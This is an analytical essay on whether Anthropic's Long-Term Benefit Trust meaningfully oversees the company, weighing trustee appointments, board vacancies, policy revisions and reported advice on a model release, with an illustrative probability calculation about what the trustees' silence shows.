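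Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, said less about the job. In the statement that Kahn reported, he said he uses AI tools in his research every day and faces the hard questions they raise for teachers. He added that, as a grandfather, he wanted to help ensure that AI benefits humanity in the long term. Anthropic also pointed to his recent writing on how AI-assisted research may be hard to reproduce when a model answers the same question differently each time. He has therefore publicly discussed a weakness of products like Anthropic's, but not how to oversee the company.

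In these statements, the trustees describe themselves as advisers more than overseers. Fontaine called the Trust a "valuable mechanism" for helping the company's leaders with critical decisions. None of the three new trustees mentioned removing a director or refusing to approve a Risk Report. The company's notice about Bernanke used the phrase "providing a check", which is stronger than anything the new trustees said. They may simply have been polite to their new colleagues.

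The Amodeis also describe trustees as a source of help. Dario Amodei said that Fontaine would strengthen the Trust's ability to guide the company through complex decisions, and Daniela Amodei said that Bernanke's judgement would help Anthropic anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Managers who value the trustees' advice are more likely to share information with them. But neither statement indicates how the Amodeis would react if the trustees tried to overrule them.

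### Former trustees

Former trustees could speak more freely than current ones. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, which he ran. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had also left by July 2026, when Anthropic's list of Bernanke's fellow trustees did not include them. None of the four appears to have published an account of how the Trust worked during their time.

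Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The public learned more about the board's position from that detail than from OpenAI's descriptions of its governance. Anthropic's former trustees may have no similar complaint. They may also have agreed to keep the Trust's business confidential, which would be normal for people who saw plans for unreleased models.

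Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar served on the Trust for about seven months before leaving to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He knows how the trustees worked during that time, but anything he says about the Trust now is also a statement by the company.

His move also affects how much weight to give sitting trustees' statements. Anthropic emphasises that trustees own none of its equity, but they could still hope for a well-paid job there later. Kahn does not report when Cuéllar and the company began to discuss the post. If they began while he was still a trustee, he was overseeing people who were deciding whether to hire him. He may have withdrawn from the Trust's work as soon as the subject came up, and nothing suggests that he acted improperly. Requiring a gap between leaving the Trust and joining the company would remove this doubt about future trustees.

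### Reports of weekly meetings

The most detailed account of the trustees' work comes from the press. Dealroom, a company that collects data on start-ups, summarised a 2026 article that made four claims about the trustees. The table compares these claims with other public evidence.

| Reported claim | Other public evidence | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trustees meet every week | None known | How long the meetings last and who attends |
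| They meet Anthropic's leaders as often as every other week | The Responsible Scaling Policy requires regular briefings | The usual frequency and who sets the agenda |
| They hear about model launches in advance | Earlier versions of the policy promised them reports before a release | How far in advance, and whether plans can still change |
| They encouraged a limited release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models | Dario Amodei has said that the company held Mythos back | Whether management had already decided |

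Only the trustees, Anthropic's directors and senior managers, and the staff who work with them could have known all this at first hand. All of them had some reason to make the Trust look active in 2026, when the company was seeking investors and articles like the one in Bilanz were calling the Trust opaque. An account of busy trustees helps answer that criticism. Summaries also tend not to distinguish named sources from anonymous ones. The four claims therefore deserve less confidence than they would if a trustee had made them on the record.

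If the first claim is accurate, the trustees meet about 50 times a year. Boards of large US companies typically meet fewer than ten times, though their meetings are long and a weekly meeting could be a half-hour call. Meeting weekly would be a serious commitment for people like Shah and Fontaine, who each run another organisation. The trustees would also have met roughly 20 times between Jay Kreps's resignation from the board in May and early October, when his seat was still empty. That would have given them many chances to discuss the vacancy, though they may have had good reasons for the delay.

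"As often as every other week" gives only the maximum frequency of meetings with leadership. There could be 26 meetings a year, or a few around a major launch and long gaps otherwise.

The claim that trustees get advance notice of launches has the best support. Under earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to sending the trustees its reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before going ahead with a release. That commitment makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove that the reports arrived in time to be useful.

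Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for its safety work, with parts removed to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. It says the trustees receive the full version, as do the board and all full-time employees.

Frequent contact with management can also make trustees less critical. If they learn about the company mainly from its executives, they will hear the executives' reasons first and may come to share their assumptions. One remedy is an outside review, which the trustees can request. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees had not requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report on its models' risks, and wrote that in their place he would at least request one next time. The trustees may have found the report convincing or thought other reviews were enough, but they have given no known public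 explanation.

### The advice on Mythos

The claim about Mythos is the most important of the four because it concerns a specific decision. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic had held the model back for four months. His account and the press report agree that caution prevailed, but they emphasise different people.

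Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei listed choices from the past year, including the delay to Mythos, that he said had helped safety and cost the company money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply, and its summary of the list does not mention the trustees. This omission is weak evidence against the press report, because Amodei was defending the company's record and had no particular reason to share the credit. People close to the Trust had an incentive to give the trustees some of the credit, even if management would have made the decision anyway.

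Both accounts could be true. The trustees might have persuaded managers who wanted a wider release, strengthened the position of managers who already favoured a limited one, or endorsed a plan that was essentially settled. The word "encouraged" fits all three possibilities better than it fits a formal veto, and neither account describes the trustees as blocking anything.

Mowshowitz doubts that any of the choices on Amodei's list were part of a "nefarious scheme", but he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did, including in ways that were not obvious to the public. He does not say which cases, but if Mythos was one of them, the company might have limited the release whatever the trustees or Amodei preferred.

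Neither the press account, as Dealroom summarised it, nor Amodei's defence of the delay establishes whether the trustees gave their advice before or after managers chose a limited release. The trustees probably had some influence if managers were still planning a general release at the time, but if managers had already chosen a limited one, the trustees were agreeing with a decision already made.

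## What the Trust can be seen to have done, and what its silence shows

The trustees can give advice in private, but the public eventually finds out when they elect a director. By November 2026, Anthropic had announced four directors whom the Trust appears to have elected, and named the Trust in three of the four notices. There is no public sign that the trustees have removed anyone.

### Four appointments and an empty seat

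Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, was the first appointee Anthropic credited to the Trust. Plushcap (2024), a site that catalogues companies' blog posts, dates the announcement to 29 May 2024. Anthropic also credited the Trust with appointing Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025 and Vas Narasimhan in April 2026.

Chris Liddell joined between the two. He was a former executive at Microsoft and General Motors who had served as a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) dates the announcement to 13 February. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that stockholders and the Trust elect the board but did not say which had chosen Liddell.

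The table compares these dates with the dates when the Trust could first fill each seat, which come mostly from the plan Vox reported in 2023 and what Anthropic's general counsel told TIME.

| Director | When the Trust could fill the seat | Announcement | Wait | Did Anthropic credit the Trust? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Autumn 2023, under the original plan | 29 May 2024 | 5 to 8 months | Yes |
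| Reed Hastings | July 2024 | May 2025 | About 10 months | Yes |
| Chris Liddell | November 2024, if this was the Trust's third seat | 13 February 2026 | About 15 months | No |
| Vas Narasimhan | Not public | 14 April 2026 | Unknown | Yes |
| Kreps's successor | May 2026 | None by 10 November 2026 | More than 5 months | Not applicable |

The last row combines two sources. loops found the seat still empty on 7 October, and Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists no new director between the prospectus filing and 10 November.

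Arithmetic supports the view that the Trust chose Liddell. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic wrote that Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board", which then had seven members. A majority of seven is at least four, and Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan make three. The fourth had to be either Liddell or Daniela Amodei, whose seat the Trust was due to take over under the 2023 plan. loops lists Amodei as one of the two directors elected by common stockholders, which leaves Liddell. Anthropic could have settled this in February by stating whether the Trust chose him.

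Every wait with a known starting point was long. Some delay was to be expected, because searches for outside directors often take several months and the Trust was short of trustees for much of this period. But the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024 and did not have one until April 2026. It lost that majority when Kreps resigned on 22 May. If loops is right about Liddell, directors chosen by the Trust outnumbered the others for 38 days in the two years after the Trust gained that right.

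While Kreps's seat was empty, the trustees added Ben Bernanke to their own ranks in July and Christopher Stubbs in October. They may have wanted to fill their own vacancies before choosing another director, which would be sensible, since Kahn reports that two of the five trustee seats were open before Stubbs joined. Even so, the four trustees remaining in July, after Bernanke joined, were enough to hold a vote.

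All four directors are experienced executives, and none is known for research on AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who left the board as Kreps arrived, had worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, so the board lost one of its closest links to that field. Shah said in the Narasimhan notice that the Trust's role is to appoint directors who will ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" its commitments to stockholders and to its mission. The appointments fit that description. Narasimhan, for instance, runs a company that cannot sell a drug until regulators approve it, which is useful experience for overseeing risky products. The choices also suggest the trustees were not trying to fill the board with technical sceptics.

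### The revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy

An appointment is evidence that the trustees acted, but not that they restrained anyone. Restraint is easier to detect in decisions where what managers wanted may have conflicted with what the mission required.

The February 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy is a good candidate, because it dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy's history, traces that commitment to the original 2023 text, which said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case. According to the essay, employees told one longtime critic more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. But the 2023 version also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match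 them. The essay describes how the policy gradually weakened, including in October 2024, and notes that Anthropic's valuation had risen before each step.

The board must consult the trustees before changing the policy, so the trustees should have had a chance to object in both October 2024 and February 2026. There is no known public record of their advice on either occasion, or of any objection. For the February revision, the only public evidence of their involvement is the rule that Anthropic had to consult them.

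The trustees were poorly placed to resist on both occasions. In October 2024 only three were in office, because they had not yet replaced Matheny and Christiano, the two with the closest ties to work on AI risk. By late February 2026 the Trust had elected at most three of the six directors, so its appointees could at most have tied a vote. If the trustees had used their right to elect a majority earlier, the directors they chose could have decided the matter.

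The revision does not prove that the Trust failed. Its defenders can argue that a careful company that stops alone only lets less careful competitors take the lead, and the trustees may have found this convincing. They may also have bargained for the approval rights they gained that year, which covered marginal-risk reports (in the same revision) and outside reviewers (on 29 April, 15 days after Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment).

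A company that wanted passive trustees would have had little reason to give them more to approve. But adding procedures for overseers is an easy way to soften the loss of a firm promise. Fifteen days is also a short time to draft and approve a policy change, so work on the April version probably began before the Trust had its majority. The sequence is weak evidence that the trustees had influence.

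### The delay to pretraining

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, when a model learns from a very large amount of data.) He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

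This surprised anyone who had accepted Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Evidently, either something changed in the following month, or the prospectus was more cautious about the company's willingness to slow down than its managers would have been in private.

The Responsible Scaling Policy entitles the trustees to regular briefings on training plans, so they could have learned about the planned run in time to argue for a delay. But there is no public evidence that they proposed, approved or opposed one.

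The timing does little to explain the delay. Stubbs had become a trustee about six weeks earlier, and trading in Anthropic's shares had begun eleven days earlier. A new trustee might have strengthened the case for caution. Managers might also have found it easier to announce it once the company had its investors' money. Or they might simply have decided that security needed more work.

The delay was also modest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Managers could have accepted a delay that small without any pressure from the trustees. If Anthropic had stopped for six months while a rival released a better model, the decision would be much harder to explain unless someone had pushed for it.

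The founders' Class F share affected the trustees' own position, which gave them a more direct reason to intervene. The board had to approve the change to the charter, so the Trust's directors either supported it or lost the vote. If Dario Amodei's interest in the founders' share counted as a conflict that barred him from breaking ties, and the board still had six members, three directors voting together could have blocked the change, which would mean that at least one of the Trust's directors did not oppose it.

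The Trust gained protection from outside investors but not from insiders. It is unclear from these terms whether the trustees bargained hard or did not bargain at all.

### The case that the Trust is weak

The argument that the Trust is weak starts with the trustees' slowness to elect directors, and does not depend on the lack of a public quarrel. Electing directors is the power they can use most easily, because they need nobody's permission, and Anthropic's promise of accountability depends mainly on their using it. They were slow to do so when the company was private, and slow again in the months before one of the largest share sales in history, when they had good reason to want their full vote on the board.

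The trustees have not visibly made up for this elsewhere. They did not request an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report. Nobody outside the company knows what they thought of Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. No former trustee has described a decision that the Trust changed. If the trustees had influenced several important decisions in three years, there would probably be at least one confirmed example by now, especially since Anthropic would benefit from publicising it.

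None of this requires bad faith. Trustees with demanding jobs elsewhere may trust managers they like and find reasonable. They may put off an awkward choice between candidates and come to see their role as giving advice, which the managers may sincerely welcome. A company could have such a board for decades without trouble and discover only in a crisis that the trustees were not used to disagreeing with anyone.

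This argument also differs from the earlier one about the rules in the unpublished trust agreement, because even excellent rules would not help if the trustees did not use them.

### The case that managers heed it

How often a power is used is a poor measure of its effect, because people who depend on someone's approval try to work out what that person will accept and adjust their plans before asking. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). An observer who counts only open refusals will miss this influence.

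The American president's veto is the standard example. Charles Cameron points out in *Veto Bargaining* (2000) that presidents veto only a small share of the bills they receive, yet the threat of a veto shapes what Congress sends them. Legislators who would rather pass a law than fight the president over it will give up some of its contents to avoid a veto.

Anthropic's managers could be in a similar position. Directors chosen by the Trust may soon outnumber the rest of the board again, because the trustees can fill the empty seat at any time. A chief executive who knows this would be unwise to surprise them with a reckless release. He would find out beforehand what worries them and change the plan, and the public would see only a plan that nobody opposed. The reported advice on Mythos would fit this account if the trustees gave it before managers had decided.

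The trustees can also make trouble for managers without using any legal power. In *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, Stan (2026) calls Bernanke a rare institutional heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. If Bernanke had resigned in protest a week before the share sale, investors would have wanted to know why. Managers had a strong incentive to avoid this, even if they believed they could win a formal dispute with the Trust.

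If the Trust's main job is to deal with extreme events, as Anthropic expected in 2023, three quiet years are no reason to think that it doesn't work.

### When silence should count against the Trust

Friedrich's rule explains how a quiet body can be powerful, but it does not show that any particular quiet body is. If a power goes unused for long enough, people may stop expecting it to be used. A British monarch last refused assent to a bill in 1708, and few people think Parliament has since drafted its laws in fear of another refusal.

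Managers can adjust their plans in advance only if they know roughly what the trustees would refuse and believe that the trustees would act. Cameron also explains why vetoes happen at all. If Congress knew exactly what a president would accept, it would rarely send him a bill he would veto. Vetoes happen partly because legislators are unsure of his limits, and presidents use them to show that they are serious. Vetoes are much more common on important bills when the president's opponents control Congress.

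The Trust is young, and Shah is the only one of its first five trustees left. Managers therefore cannot have known from experience how this group would respond to a dangerous but profitable model. If the Trust were powerful, it should have had a few early clashes with managers while each side learned the other's limits, unless they talked often enough to avoid them. The reported weekly meetings would help explain why no clash became public, though the evidence for those meetings is second-hand.

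The empty seat also makes a threat by the trustees to elect another director less convincing, because they have had months to fill it and have not. Managers might still fear that a serious dispute would prompt the trustees to act, but they have seen little evidence that the trustees would do so quickly.

### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers help show how much each observation should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the Trust is strong, meaning that managers *heed* it, and a 25% chance of each of two kinds of weakness. The trustees might be *inattentive*, rarely looking closely enough to disagree, or managers might *ignore* their objections.

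The public can learn of a clash only if a serious disagreement remains after private discussion and somebody then reveals it. So, for a period of three years:

chance of silence = 1 − (chance of a serious unresolved disagreement × chance that it becomes public)

| Kind of Trust | Starting estimate | Chance of an unresolved disagreement | Chance of silence if 20% of disagreements become public | Chance of silence if 90% become public |
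| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heeded | 50% | 20% | 96% | 82% |
| Inattentive | 25% | 10% | 98% | 91% |
| Ignored | 25% | 70% | 86% | 37% |

If only 20% of disagreements become public, three years without a public clash are likely whether the Trust is strong or weak. The probability is 96% for a strong Trust and 92% for a weak one (the average of 98% and 86%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.04, so the silence would raise a reader's estimate that the Trust is strong only from 50% to 51%.

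An empty board seat is more informative than the Trust's silence because the trustees themselves control whether it is filled. Suppose a strong Trust, one that managers heed, would leave a seat empty for more than five months 25% of the time, an inattentive one 60% of the time and an ignored one 40% of the time. Averaging the last two gives 50% for a weak Trust, twice the figure for a strong one. The vacancy alone would lower the estimate that the Trust is strong from 50% to 33%. Taking the silence into account as well gives 34%.

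These results depend on the assumptions. Even diligent trustees might have had good reason to wait for the share sale, perhaps because the best candidates wanted to see how it went. If a strong Trust would leave the seat empty 40% of the time and a weak one 55% of the time, the vacancy would lower the estimate only to 42%. The earlier waits of 10 and 15 months make this explanation less persuasive, because no public offering was imminent then. But they aren't entirely separate evidence, since a shortage of trustees could explain more than one of them.

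Silence would be more informative if the trustees were likely to reveal a serious disagreement. If they had a 90% chance of disclosing one, a strong Trust would be silent 82% of the time and a weak one 64% of the time. The silence alone would then raise the probability that the Trust is strong from 50% to 56%, and taking the vacancy into account would lower it to 37%.

The change is larger for the two kinds of weakness. At 90%, silence alone lowers the estimate that managers ignore the trustees from 25% to 13%, because ignored trustees would probably have complained in public. But it raises the estimate that the trustees are inattentive from 25% to 31%, because trustees who do not notice problems have nothing to disclose. Silence would therefore not be very reassuring even if the trustees had a firm habit of speaking out.

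The chance that a disagreement would be disclosed is probably closer to 20% than to 90%. The trustees have made no known promise to reveal disagreements, and former trustees have been just as quiet. The lack of a public clash is therefore weak evidence for both the Trust's defenders and its critics.

### Evidence that would separate the two cases better

The trustees could make their silence more informative by promising to disclose any serious disagreement they failed to resolve. They could do this in their annual commentary without revealing anything about unreleased models. A sentence such as "we refused no approvals this year and asked for no decision to be reconsidered" would have some value because it is specific enough to be false. If the sentence disappeared the next year, readers would know to ask why. To rule out inattention, the trustees would also need to say how many Risk Reports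 they had examined and what they had asked about them.

A refusal to approve a Risk Report would be stronger evidence of a working check, and so would a documented change to the company's plans. For example, Anthropic could publish a dated account of a plan to release a model widely, the trustees' objection, and the narrower release that followed. Managers would have to confirm that they had intended the wider release. One such account would be better evidence than years of general statements that the trustees' advice is valuable.

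Outsiders can also look for influence without anyone's cooperation. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran studied whether Congress controlled the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Congress seldom intervened openly, which could mean that it had no control or that the agency already did what Congress wanted. They found that the agency's choice of cases changed along with the membership of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it.

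A similar study of Anthropic would examine whether the company's conduct changes when the trustees do. For example, Bernanke's arrival might precede more detailed reporting on AI's economic effects, and the arrival of a trustee with a background in AI safety might precede more outside reviews. One such change would prove little, because managers might have made it anyway. A pattern over several appointments would be stronger evidence of the trustees' influence, particularly if the changes cost the company money.

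The next appointment to Kreps's old seat, which Anthropic will have to report to the SEC, will provide some evidence too. If the trustees choose someone whom management did not propose and who has a record of opposing executives on safety, that would be evidence that the Trust is independent. If the seat is still empty when the first annual report comes out in 2027, the explanation that the trustees were waiting for the share sale will no longer be plausible.
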